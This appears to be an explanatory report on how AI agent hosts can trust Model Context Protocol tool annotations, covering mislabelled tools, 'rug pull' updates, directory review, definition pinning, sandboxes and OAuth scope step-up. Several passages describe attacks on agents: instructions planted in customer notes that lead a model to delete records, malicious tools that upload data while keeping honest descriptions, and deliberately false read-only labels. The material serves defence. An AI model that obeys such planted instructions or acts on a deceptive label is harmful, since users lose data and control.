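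The documentation for one server, `zerops-mcp`, described read-only access to GitHub, but the code contained an undocumented function, `updateUser`, that changes user information. The documentation for another, `longport-mcp`, which connects to a trading service, omitted the functions that place and cancel orders.

MCPDiff's 13% is weaker evidence about annotations than DCIChecker's result. A host receives the tool list, not the README, so a provider could leave order placement out of the README and still describe and annotate the tool correctly. MCPDiff also ignores described behavior that the code doesn't implement, which is the most common mismatch in DCIChecker's results. When Shi, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiff from its published description, their version caught only 90 of their 197 confirmed mismatches.

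### Honest mistakes

Many false declarations probably come from carelessness. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found wrong explanations of tool arguments on 3,449 of 10,831 servers and attributed such flaws to a habit of writing the code first and the description last.

DCIChecker's results fit this explanation. Just 183 servers, each with three or more faulty tools, accounted for 60.3% of all mismatches. On servers with several mismatches, about two-thirds of the faulty tools had their server's most common type of mismatch. Shi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers reuse the same templates and habits across a server. The same could happen with annotations if a developer copies one block of hints to every tool.

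### Drift after an update

A declaration can also become false when the code changes. Li and colleagues give the example of a tool that looks up a user's profile and also records the time of the lookup in the database. A developer could add the code that records the time in a minor update and forget that the tool was marked read-only.

No one seems to have measured how often hints change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that 3.3% of servers changed their registry description within 30 days, and that about 19% changed some part of their registry entry within 89 days. But these entries describe whole servers rather than individual tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 72,606 version records in the registry and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. To track changes in hints, someone would have to query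 the servers repeatedly.

A host may also miss a change that the provider has declared correctly. Most developers build servers with a software kit that handles the protocol's messages. If a server has declared that it can notify clients when its tool list changes, the protocol recommends that it do so. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) found that the official Python kit had a function for sending this notice but did not call it when a server added or changed a tool. A host that had stored `readOnlyHint: true` could keep using that value after the provider corrected it to `false`. According to Shi, Zhang and colleagues, nearly 40% of working servers use Python.

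Yang and colleagues found this gap by comparing the ten official kits with the 275 clauses of the protocol's mid-2025 version. Their program picked out the relevant code in each kit, and a language model judged whether it implemented the clause. They counted 1,270 omissions, ranging from 80 in the Go kit to more than 200 in the PHP kit. Only about a fifth involved unconditional requirements. The rest involved clauses that were optional or applied only in certain situations. A manual check of 20 reported omissions per kit found that 14% on average were false alarms, including seven of the 20 for Python.

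In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to newer versions of two kits. They looked for requirements that a kit failed to enforce and confirmed most of the gaps by running code that broke the rule. They found 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. Both kits had passed every applicable check in the protocol's official test suite.

Fixing every such gap would help hosts receive current, well-formed annotations, but those annotations could still be false. A kit can check that `readOnlyHint` is set to true or false, but not whether the provider chose the right value.

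### Deceit

A provider can also mislabel a tool on purpose. None of these studies measures how often this happens, because researchers can't tell from a mismatch between text and code whether it was deliberate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues count mismatches regardless of intent. Even overclaiming, which looks like optimism about unfinished features, could be an attempt to get agents to choose the provider's tool over a competitor's.

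Deceit is probably rare among the mismatches they found, but their method is also poorly suited to finding it. They could examine only published code, and a dishonest provider can keep its code private or run something different from what it publishes. Users of a remote server can't see which code it is running.

Deliberately false labels may therefore do harm out of proportion to their number. A careless error can add or remove a prompt, but a dishonest provider will choose a label that removes one. The provider can also wait until users rely on the tool before changing what it does, and to the host that change would look the same as drift.

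## When a provider's declaration can be relied on

A declaration that loosens a host's checks is safe to follow only if it is true, so the host needs more evidence for it than for one that adds a check. If a provider labels a tool as destructive, the host asks the user one more question. A wrong label wastes a few seconds, so the host can accept it from almost anyone. But the host may stop asking when a tool is labeled read-only, and if that label is wrong, the user can lose whatever the tool destroys.

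### How rare a harmful false hint must be

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a confirmation prompt costs 0.05 euros of the user's time and a wrongful deletion costs 500 euros. Let p be the chance that a tool's read-only hint is false and the call does harm. Skipping the prompt saves 0.05 euros and adds an expected loss of p × 500 euros, so it pays only if

p < 0.05 / 500 = 1 in 10,000.

This chance, p, is the share of read-only hints that are false multiplied by the share of calls to the mislabelled tools that do harm. If 1 in 100 hints were false and 1 in 50 of those calls did harm, p would be 1 in 5,000, and the host should keep asking. If only 1 in 200 of those calls did harm, p would be 1 in 20,000, and the host could skip the prompt. Nobody seems to have measured either share for MCP's hints. Researchers have found mismatches between code and descriptions in roughly a tenth of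 tools, so there is little reason to assume that false hints are extremely rare.

The calculation assumes that users who see the prompt always stop a harmful call. If they stop only half of these calls, the prompt prevents half the loss, and the threshold rises to 1 in 5,000. The calculation also assumes that false hints are accidental. A dishonest provider chooses when its tool does harm, so an average over careless providers can't be used to estimate the risk from a dishonest one.

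By the same numbers, a prompt is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 10,000, so a host has reason to heed a provider's warnings even if nearly all of them are wrong.

One objection is that cautious providers will label everything as destructive and flood users with prompts. At these prices, 10,000 needless prompts cost as much as one wrongful deletion, and a company with 100 employees who each see 20 a day would reach that number in five days. The employees may also stop reading the prompts. If they then block only 1 in 10 harmful calls, every prompt loses most of its value, including those for accurately labeled tools.

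A host that ignores a "destructive" label loosens its own checks, so it needs the same evidence it would need to accept a "read-only" label. If the host had grounds to believe read-only labels, accurate ones would also remove many needless prompts for tools that now have no label.

### Servers run by the host's own organisation

According to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, a company that runs its own servers behind a login can base policy on those servers' annotations, but annotations from a random server on the internet are "informational at best". If the employee's company wrote `query_customers`, it has no obvious reason to deceive its own staff. It can also read the code and correct a wrong label.

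Shared ownership doesn't prevent mistakes, though. A developer inside the company can copy a block of hints from one tool to another as easily as anyone else. The server may also contain other people's code. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists a malicious update to a dependency (a package the server's code relies on) among the ways a trusted server can turn harmful.

The maintainers add that most clients don't distinguish between internal and outside servers, and treat installation as the sign of trust. But installation shows only that somebody wanted the tool, and people may also want a malicious tool if it looks useful.

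### Review by a directory

OpenAI and Anthropic both screen servers before listing them in a public directory, and both require annotations. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require providers to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` explicitly to true or false on every tool. Anthropic's submission checklist requires a title and whichever of `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` applies. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can then run read-only tools without asking the user to confirm each call, but it always asks before running destructive tools.

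Many providers did not meet this requirement. In a FAQ for server developers, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections to missing annotations. Copying the FAQ's example would not have fixed the problem, because it puts `readOnlyHint` directly in the tool's entry rather than inside the `annotations` block, where the protocol defines it.

The directories also use stricter definitions than the protocol. Under the protocol, `send_email` is additive and so not destructive. OpenAI wants `destructiveHint: true` for any message that can't be taken back, and it doesn't accept `false` just because an action can be undone. Anthropic's checklist mentions only read-only tools and tools that "modify or delete data", so it's unclear how to classify a tool that only adds something. The stricter definitions probably serve users better, but a host that receives `destructiveHint: false` for a mail tool can't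 tell whether the provider made a mistake or followed the protocol.

Both companies restrict catch-all tools, which do too many different things for a single label to be informative. Anthropic rejects a tool that accepts both read and write requests, even if its description explains the difference. OpenAI forbids generic tools that run operations the provider hasn't listed separately for review.

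Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a provider first verifies its identity. OpenAI's portal then imports the server's tool list, including annotations, and the provider supplies test prompts with expected responses and, if the server needs a login, demo account credentials. OpenAI may run automated scans or review the server manually. OpenAI lists hints that don't match a tool's behaviour as a common reason for rejection. A developer's forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, quotes a rejection on this ground. The quoted passage doesn't identify the tool or the hint, and it includes a request to confirm that no value is missing, so it isn't clear whether the reviewers had found a false hint or an empty one.

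Anthropic automatically scans each submitted server for compliance with its policy and lists it as "Community" by default. It may select servers it considers highly useful for a slower review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Servers that pass are labeled "Verified". Anthropic tells users that even this review "isn't a security audit" and that a developer can change its tools afterwards. Tools run the same way under either label, so a provider can remove prompts in Claude by marking a tool read-only, even if the server has had only an automated scan.

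A functional test is also a weak check on a hint. The reviewer calls a search tool with valid arguments and sees whether it returns sensible results. If the server runs on the provider's machines, the reviewer doesn't see what else it does, such as sending a copy of the search to a third party. Anthropic's directory policy provides for ongoing as well as initial reviews, which may catch some later changes. Neither company appears to have published how many false hints its reviewers miss. Both directories exclude tools that transfer money, which limits the damage from missed hints.

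### Signed and pinned definitions

A review or approval covers a tool only as it was at the time. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, describes a "rug pull", in which a provider maliciously changes a tool after the user has approved it. In its example, a wallpaper tool keeps the name "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" while new code searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds. Clients often tie approval to the tool's name, so they don't prompt the user to approve the tool again if the name stays the same.

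A host can guard against part of this by pinning the definition. When the user approves a tool, the host computes a hash of the tool's name, description, argument types and annotations. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the input changes. Whenever the host fetches the tool list again, it recomputes the hash and asks for a new approval if it has changed. Web browsers have a similar mechanism, Subresource Integrity, which ensures that a third-party script hasn't changed since the website's developer approved it (Christodorescu et al.).

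OpenAI does something comparable for its whole directory. It stores a snapshot of each published definition and periodically compares it with what the server now offers. New tools stay unavailable, and changed tools keep their old definitions, until they pass automated checks. An incomplete check doesn't count as approval. A provider can't move its server to another hostname without submitting a new plugin, which rules out the simplest way of redirecting users to an attacker's machine.

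This procedure seems to treat corrections the same way as suspicious changes. If a provider discovers that a tool labelled read-only writes to a database and fixes the label, the false label stays in effect until the update passes. A host could safely apply that correction at once and hold back only changes that would remove a prompt.

The larger gap is that a tool's definition is separate from the code the tool runs. OpenAI keeps no copy of the server's code, and changes on the server take effect before any scan. If the wallpaper tool's provider changed only the code, the hash of the definition would stay the same.

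With a local server, the host can pin the code too. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a scheme in which the publisher signs a release with a private key. A release is one exact package version, including its code and dependencies, and is identified by a hash. The host stores the publisher's public key and uses it to check that release and every later one. A valid signature proves who published the files and that nobody has altered them since, but the code can still misuse the data it receives, because the signed package may contain a hidden routine or a compromised dependency.

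Trusting a publisher's key also means accepting that publisher's next release, good or bad. Pinning a single release avoids this, but delays security fixes until someone approves them. In both cases, the host needs some other reason to believe the labels.

### A manifest kept by the host

A host can also write its own labels instead of relying on the provider's. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a system for authorizing agents' calls, keeps two lists of tools. The model reads an ordinary catalogue, which may contain the providers' descriptions. The software that checks calls uses a separate manifest of reviewed tools, which records each tool's identity, argument types and kind of effect, and marks the arguments that need protection. A provider's description can therefore influence the calls the model proposes without changing which calls the software permits.

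For the employee's assistant, such a manifest could classify `query_customers` as reading, `delete_records` as deletion and `send_email` as communication, with the recipient as a protected argument. These categories are more specific than the protocol's hints, and the provider of `send_email` can't reclassify its tool into a milder category.

Whoever writes the manifest has to find out what each tool does, and usually knows less about it than the provider. If they copy the provider's annotations into the manifest, the host gains only protection against later changes to the labels. The work is manageable for a company with a few dozen tools, but much harder for a host that lets users connect any of the thousands of servers in the public registry. The manifest can also go out of date when a server's code changes, so the host has to combine it with pinning or repeated checks.

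### Testing what a tool does

Reviewers and manifest writers could use software to examine tools. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested how much different kinds of evidence help. They assembled eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones derived from real open-source tools. Each malicious variant kept the original's function and description. For example, one queries a database as advertised but also sends the records to a remote address.

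ToolGuardian collects up to four kinds of evidence about a tool. It reads the description and related documents, then records the tool's system calls, which are requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection. Next, it runs the tool with typical inputs and simulated outside services and notes the effects. Finally, it analyses the source code, if available. It turns the results into facts, including mismatches such as a network connection that the description doesn't mention. A policy then rejects the tool, admits it with restrictions or a warning, or admits it freely.

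The researchers applied the policy in three ways: with logical rules, risk scores and a language model. These are the results for the logical rules.

| Evidence (each row adds to the one above) | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| System calls | 5 | 0 | 81% |
| Effects in a simulated run | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| Source code | 7 | 2 | 81% |

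The rules did no better than chance with descriptions alone, which is unsurprising because the malicious tools had kept the original descriptions. Watching the tools run helped most. With source code, the rules caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones. One of these was a terminal controller, whose legitimate functions include running programs and capturing the screen.

In deciding whether a host can skip prompts, ToolGuardian's treatment of harmless tools matters more than its accuracy. It never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, whatever the evidence. In the most accurate setting, it restricted all eight harmless tools, and it restricted or warned about the two malicious tools it didn't reject. ToolGuardian could therefore identify some tools to keep out, but it didn't clear any as safe to run unsupervised.

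The test set is also very small. A single tool changes the accuracy by six percentage points, and zero wrongful rejections among eight tools is consistent with a true rate of about 31%. A host that needed to show only that fewer than 1 in 10,000 calls were harmful, as in the illustration above, would still need about 30,000 independent calls without a failure to reach the same level of confidence. ToolGuardian's second stage, which checks individual calls against the task, judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, but Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios and the rules together.

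*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that checks MCP servers for risky abilities, such as writing files or running commands. Its static part searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns that suggest these abilities. Its dynamic part runs the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile inputs, and monitors its system calls, file access and network connections from the operating system's kernel.

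The researchers tried both parts on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static part flagged both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, a language it can't yet analyse. The dynamic part flagged all nine, but the set contained no harmless servers, so a program that flagged everything would have scored just as well. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score of 60.7 out of 100, though their flaws ranged from planted instructions to outdated packages, so the monitor may have been reacting to something JavaScript servers commonly do rather than to the flaws.

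The program mcp-sec-audit flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) from MCPTox, a collection of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. Huang and colleagues also report that it flagged 100% of samples with explicit signs of a risky ability, but the program is designed to find those signs. The program rated 92.3% of the results as low risk and the rest as medium, although all the samples were attacks.

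Tests of this kind are better at refuting a read-only label than at confirming one. A single observed write to a customer database proves the label false, but clean runs show only that the tool wrote nothing with the inputs tested. A malicious tool can be designed to do harm only when it receives a particular input or setting. Source code analysis covers paths that a test run misses, but it also flags code that never runs.

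### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox restricts what a program can do, whatever its provider has declared. Suppose the host starts a local server in a container with read-only access to the user's files. If a tool labelled read-only tries to overwrite one of those files, the operating system blocks the write regardless of the label. Similarly, if the server can connect only to the company's database, a hidden routine cannot upload customer records elsewhere.

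*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* describes two systems of this type. AgentBound gives each server a manifest of permissions and enforces it in a container that lasts for the whole session. MCPGuard-Dynamic uses the operating system's kernel to restrict which files, programs and network destinations a server can use. For servers that need file access, mcp-sec-audit recommends exposing only the necessary directories, preferably read-only.

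Such measures also change the calculation about prompts. Checking a label is meant to show that p is tiny, whereas a sandbox or a delayed deletion reduces the damage when the label is false. If the company could restore a wrongly deleted row for 5 euros instead of losing 500, the threshold would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a rate that somebody could realistically test.

But the restrictions have to fit the job. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* notes that a local server is usually a single process that handles every call in a session. If the same server offers `query_customers` and `delete_records`, a sandbox around it has to allow deletion, so it can't stop the query tool from deleting rows. The company would have to put the tools in separate servers, each with its own database login. A network limit can also allow too much, because it restricts where a request goes but not what it does. If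 PocketOS had allowed its coding agent to reach Railway's API for legitimate work, the same rule would have let the deletion through.

A host can't sandbox a remote server, because the code runs on the provider's machines. The host can only limit the arguments and credential it sends with each call.

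## OAuth scopes: limits the provider enforces itself

The credential that a host sends with a call can limit what the call is allowed to do. Many remote servers use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a person's account without learning the password. The program receives a token with scopes, which are named permissions such as "read customers", and the provider's server can refuse any call that those scopes don't cover. This works even if the host ignores the scopes. But scopes are often much broader than the task requires, and they usually remain valid after it ends.

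### Roles, tokens and scopes

OAuth defines four roles. In the employee's task, they would be filled like this:

- The resource owner is the person who can grant access to the data, here the employee.
- The client is the program that wants access, here the part of the host that talks to the database's MCP server.
- The resource server holds the data and answers requests. This is the MCP server that offers `query_customers` and `delete_records`.
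- The authorization server logs the employee in and issues tokens. It can be part of the provider's service or a separate one.

The authorization server shows the employee a consent screen, which normally names the client and lists the scopes it has requested. If the employee agrees, the client receives an access token, a string it attaches to every request. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who obtains the string can use.

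Suppose the token carries only a read scope, and an instruction planted in a customer's notes leads the model to propose a deletion. The server refuses the call because the token has no delete scope, even if the provider forgot to annotate the tool and the host has no rule about it.

Scopes protect a server only if it checks each call against the scopes in the caller's token. They also restrict only the caller. If the code behind `query_customers` secretly writes to the database, a read scope won't stop it, because the server uses its own database login. So a read scope is no evidence that a tool's `readOnlyHint` is true.

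### From a read scope to a delete scope

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under *Authorization*, part of MCP's July 2026 specification, servers that restrict access over HTTP should follow the protocol's OAuth rules. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment, such as a key in the user's settings, so the exchange below doesn't apply to them. The exchange uses invented addresses and scope names and leaves out routine headers.

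The client first calls `query_customers` without a token. The server refuses with status code 401, which means that the caller has to log in:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://crm.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="customers:read"
```

The client doesn't yet know where the employee can log in. It fetches the document at the `resource_metadata` address:

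```json
{
  "resource": "https://crm.example.com/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example.com"],
  "scopes_supported": ["customers:read"]
}
```

The client fetches another document from `login.example.com` that lists the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. It also has to identify itself there. The protocol's preferred method is now for the client to give the web address of a document describing it, which works without any earlier arrangement between the two sides.

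Next, the client chooses which scopes to request. The 401 message named `customers:read`, so it requests that one and opens the employee's browser at this address:

```text
https://login.example.com/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fhost.example%2Fclient.json
  &scope=customers%3Aread
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcrm.example.com%2Fmcp
  &code_challenge=...
```

After the employee logs in and agrees, the browser passes a one-time code back to the client, which exchanges it for an access token. The client derives the `code_challenge` from a secret that it reveals only during this exchange, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.

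The `resource` field identifies the one server the client wants the token for. Each MCP server must check that a token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. A malicious mail server therefore can't use the token it receives to read the customer database.

The client repeats its search with the token and gets the 40 rows. When the model proposes `delete_records`, the client sends the same token, and the server refuses with 403, which means that the login is valid but doesn't permit this operation:

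```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="customers:delete",
  resource_metadata="https://crm.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  error_description="Deleting customer records requires customers:delete"
```

The client adds the new scope to the one it already requested and sends the employee back to the authorization server with `customers:read customers:delete`. If the employee agrees, the client gets a new token and retries the deletion. The specification calls this the step-up authorization flow. It entered the protocol in November 2025, according to that revision's change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

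A server can look at a call's arguments before deciding which scopes the call needs, so scopes are more flexible than annotations, which cover the whole tool. For example, the provider of `delete_records` could require `customers:delete-test` if every row to be deleted carries the test mark, and a stronger scope otherwise. But the provider would have to know what the mark means and who can set it.

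### Who decides what a token permits

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which operations each scope covers | Tool provider |
| Which scopes a refused call needs | Tool provider, in the 401 or 403 message |
| Which scopes to request | Platform, through the host's client |
| Whether to grant them | User, or an administrator for some permissions |
| How long access lasts | Whoever runs the authorization server |
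| Whether the token is sufficient for a call | Tool provider, on every call |

The other parties can choose only among the scopes the provider has defined. If the provider puts reading and deleting under one scope, no client, user or administrator can grant either permission without the other. MCP doesn't define a scope for each tool or require providers to do so.

Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes how the software company WunderGraph divides access to its own MCP server. An agent needs `mcp:connect` to connect, `mcp:tools:read` to list the tools, and `mcp:tools:call` to call any of them. Each tool also has its own required scopes, such as `employees:read` for `get_employees` and `employees:write` for `update_employee_mood`. The server's operator sets these in a configuration file or derives them from marks in the data schema.

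Some providers are less careful. *MCP-38* describes servers that add scopes with each new feature and never remove them when the provider retires the feature, but it gives no figures for how common this is.

Administrators matter most where a permission covers a whole organisation. In Microsoft 365, an app can act on behalf of a signed-in user and access only what that user can, or it can hold permissions of its own. According to *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026), the second kind typically requires an administrator's consent and may give the app access to every mailbox or file in the organisation.

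### The loop of repeated consent

Step-up authorization failed in WunderGraph's first test. Its engineers connected the example client from MCP's official TypeScript kit to a server with separate scopes for reading and writing. The client could read employees, but when it tried to change a record, the browser's consent page opened again and again. Soormally traces the loop as follows:

1. The client calls `update_employee_mood` with a token that carries `employees:read`.
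2. The server refuses and names `employees:write`.
3. The client requests only `employees:write`. The new token replaces the old one, so the client can no longer read.
4. The next request that needs `employees:read` fails. The client requests only that scope and loses the right to write.
5. The client tries to write again, and the cycle starts over.

The immediate cause was a line of code that overwrote the client's stored scope instead of adding to it. The client's developers had some excuse, because the Model Context Protocol specification then in force recommended that servers demanding a new scope also list the scopes the client already had. A client could then request exactly what the message listed and lose nothing. WunderGraph's server listed only the scope that the operation needed. This was also defensible, because RFC 6750, the OAuth standard for bearer tokens, defines the scope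 field that way, and MCP's own security advice recommended precise demands.

The same specification advised clients to limit their retries. A limit would have stopped the browser from reopening forever, but the agent still couldn't have finished a task that needed both scopes.

WunderGraph argued that the client should keep track of the scopes it has collected, because a server has a record of what each operation requires but may not have one of what it has already demanded from a client. The July 2026 specification adopted this approach. The server names the scopes for the current operation and needn't repeat earlier ones, and the client requests those scopes along with any it requested before. WorkOS, a company that sells login services, identifies the change as SEP-2350. WunderGraph also built a setting that makes its server repeat the token's existing scopes, for clients that still overwrite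 them.

Under the new rule, the client combines the scopes it needs now with those it has already requested, even any that the user refused. Suppose the employee declines `customers:delete` and later asks for an export that needs `customers:export`. A client that follows the rule literally will request the delete scope again along with the export scope, and an employee in a hurry may now accept both.

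### Clients that handle refusals differently

A developer's forum post, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, pointed out that the documentation for OpenAI's Apps SDK didn't match this flow. The SDK is a kit for building apps that run inside ChatGPT and use MCP servers. The MCP specification has the server answer with a 403, but the SDK documentation said to return a tool result with an error flag and put the challenge in the result's metadata, under the key `mcp/www_authenticate`.

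The example quoted in the post has the error code `insufficient_scope`, but the accompanying text says the caller sent no token. Under the MCP specification, a request with no token should get a 401. The example also doesn't name the scope the client should request.

Either form can stop the deletion, as long as the server checks the token before running the tool. But a client that expects a 403 would treat OpenAI's version as an ordinary tool error and might pass it to the model as text. A client that checks only the tool result might treat a 403 as a failed connection. In both cases the user never sees the consent screen that would let the task continue. An HTTP response has only one status code, so a provider who wants to support both kinds of client would have to identify which kind is calling.

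It's unclear whether the difference persists. A later version of OpenAI's *Authentication* page lists a header on a 401 response as one way to tell ChatGPT where to find the server's metadata, so OpenAI and the specification agree on the first login. That doesn't show whether ChatGPT opens a new consent screen when a server answers a later call with a 403. In an undated post, *ChatGPT does not re-trigger OAuth on 401 + WWW-Authenticate*, a developer reports that even after a 401 for an expired token, ChatGPT only told the user in text to log in again.

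Other clients have had similar trouble. In February, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the code editor Cursor offered no way to grant an additional scope during a session, so the user had to log out and go through consent again. Someone who replied offering to pass the report to Cursor's team had trouble finding a server to test it on. All the servers this person used gave the agent the same permissions as the user's account.

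These failures are safe in themselves because the server still refuses the call. But a provider whose customers get stuck at the first 403 has a reason to demand every scope at the first login, and then it never issues a token limited to reading.

### Requesting everything that the server advertises

Even a client that follows the specification can end up with every scope at once. If the 401 message doesn't list any scopes, the client should request every scope in `scopes_supported`. According to the November 2025 specification, this fallback exists because a general-purpose client usually doesn't know enough to choose among a provider's scopes. Requesting all of them leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user.

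The fallback is reasonable only if the list is short. Under the specification, `scopes_supported` is meant to contain the minimum for basic functions, with further scopes requested when an operation needs them. But a provider could easily take the field's name to mean everything the server supports and fill it in that way. The sample document in OpenAI's authentication guide lists both `files:read` and `files:write`. If a server published that list and sent a 401 without a scope, a client would request write access before the user had asked for any change.

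*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests a more general reason for broad requests. Agents are useful because they can handle tasks that nobody specified in advance, which tempts developers to give them broad credentials at the start. A developer who doesn't know whether the next user will want to search for something or delete it can avoid interruptions by requesting permission for both.

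### Scopes cover kinds of operation

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the main weakness of scopes with a request to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user to let the agent make transfers, but an ordinary scope doesn't record the amount or the recipient, so the agent could use the resulting token to send $5,000 to someone else or pay Bob twice. When Sharma and colleagues simulated calls with altered amounts and recipients, every one passed a scope check. This follows from how such scopes work, so the test doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

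A provider could define narrower scopes, such as one for transfers of up to $500. Sharma and colleagues object that this would require a huge number of scopes, since each combination of recipient, account and amount needs its own. Some limits also depend on values that are unknown when the user consents. If the task is to transfer a quarter of the balance at one bank to an account at another, the permitted amount is unknown until the first bank reports the balance.

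Their objection is strongest for payments. For deletion, a few scopes could provide much of the protection needed: one for test rows, one for live rows, and perhaps one for deleting more than 100 rows at once. But the server still couldn't determine what the employee meant, so a scope that covers live rows would also allow the mistaken deletion of Testa.

Scopes on one server also have no effect on another. An agent can fetch the customer list with a token limited to `customers:read`, then email the list out with a separate token for the mail server, without exceeding either token's scopes.

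### A task may have no smallest scope

Common security advice for developers is to request the least access that a task needs. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested whether a single least set of permissions exists for a task, using Microsoft's and Google's tables of the permissions that authorise each operation.

Xu writes M(s) for the set of operations that scope s permits. A grant F is a set of scopes, and it permits A(F), the union of M(s) over all scopes s in F. The grant is sufficient for a task T if it permits every operation in the task, that is, if T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant permits only a proper subset of A(F). A task may have no single smallest grant, because it can have several minimal grants that each permit something the others don't.

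For example, two Google scopes are each minimal for reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The `bigquery` scope permits 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to data, while `cloud-platform.read-only` permits 565 operations in 27 services. Someone worried about damage would choose the read-only scope, but someone worried about a leak might choose `bigquery` because it is narrower.

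This happened in 29.8% to 33.3% of Xu's tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, but in only 3.2% of the tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these percentages reflect how the two companies drew up their scopes, not how often a working agent runs into the problem.

Two Microsoft permissions are minimal for listing and creating certain access grants, but one gives access to 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation) and the other to 11. Microsoft rates both at the highest of its four privilege levels, so an administrator choosing between them by that rating would see no difference.

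Xu also asked six language models to choose, from the grants sufficient for a Microsoft Graph task, the one that granted the least additional authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But a test for excessive permissions can miss poor choices. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was better on at least one of four measures of risk and no worse on the rest. The measures were the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether the grant reached administrative functions.

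In MCP's step-up flow, the server names the scopes, so the model doesn't normally choose them. The 403 message can list only one set of scopes, so a provider that accepts alternative sets must pick one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, but the message has no field for them.

### Evidence on excessive permissions

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of the access granted to agents' MCP connections goes unused. The closest figures cover how many MCP servers use OAuth and what access ordinary apps request.

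Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched the internet for remote MCP servers and found 7,973 that responded (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026).

| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No login | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

OAuth scopes can therefore limit agents on fewer than a third of these servers. A provider can also restrict a fixed key, but the client then has no standard way to request additional access when it needs it. Most of the servers without a login that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database that let anyone who could connect query more than 5,000 internal records, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

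Servers can also implement OAuth badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. Many involved automatic registration of new clients, which could let an attacker register a program they control and trick a user into authorizing it. A well-chosen scope would limit what the attacker could access but wouldn't prevent the attack. The 119 servers aren't a random sample, since all of them supported this kind of registration, which the protocol now discourages. The study looked for faults in the login process and didn't assess how broad the scopes were.

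In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 ordinary apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and concluded that 50 of them (81%) requested more data than they needed. Two of the researchers judged each app's needs from its description because they couldn't see its source code, so the exact share depends on their interpretation. Often developers had no choice, because the provider offered no narrower scope that would work. For example, an app that extracts travel plans from flight confirmations has to request access to all of a user's Gmail messages.

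Narrower scopes might also help providers attract users. In the same study, 100 participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse specific permission requests than conventional ones.

Longo and colleagues looked for unusual permissions among Microsoft 365 apps by comparing each app with others that had a similar purpose. They found many apps that requested access to an entire organisation's directory, calendars or files without an obvious need. But they could assess only the 1,069 apps, out of more than 8,000, that disclosed both a description and their permissions. Users may also have difficulty assessing apps. When the researchers installed a Wikipedia app through three Microsoft channels, only the one for Teams showed any information about permissions.

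Agents may well be worse than these apps, because they have no fixed purpose to judge their requests against. The comment from the Cursor forum fits this guess, but it reflects one person's experience.

### Access that outlasts the task

After the 40 rows are deleted, the client still holds a token with `customers:delete`. The next morning the employee asks for a list of new customers, and one of those customers has planted an instruction in the notes field. This time the server won't return a 403 for a deletion, because the token already permits it.

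The specification contributes to this because it describes how a client adds scopes but has no step for giving one up when a task ends. The union rule prevents the loop that WunderGraph found, but it also makes a client's access grow towards every scope it has ever needed for the user's tasks.

Excess access arises when a client carries scopes from one task into the next, not from requesting scopes one at a time in itself. Xu generated 23,448 workflows from Google's interfaces and simulated a client that made the narrowest available addition to its scopes at each step. In at least 98.8% of workflows, the client finished with no more access than the whole workflow required.

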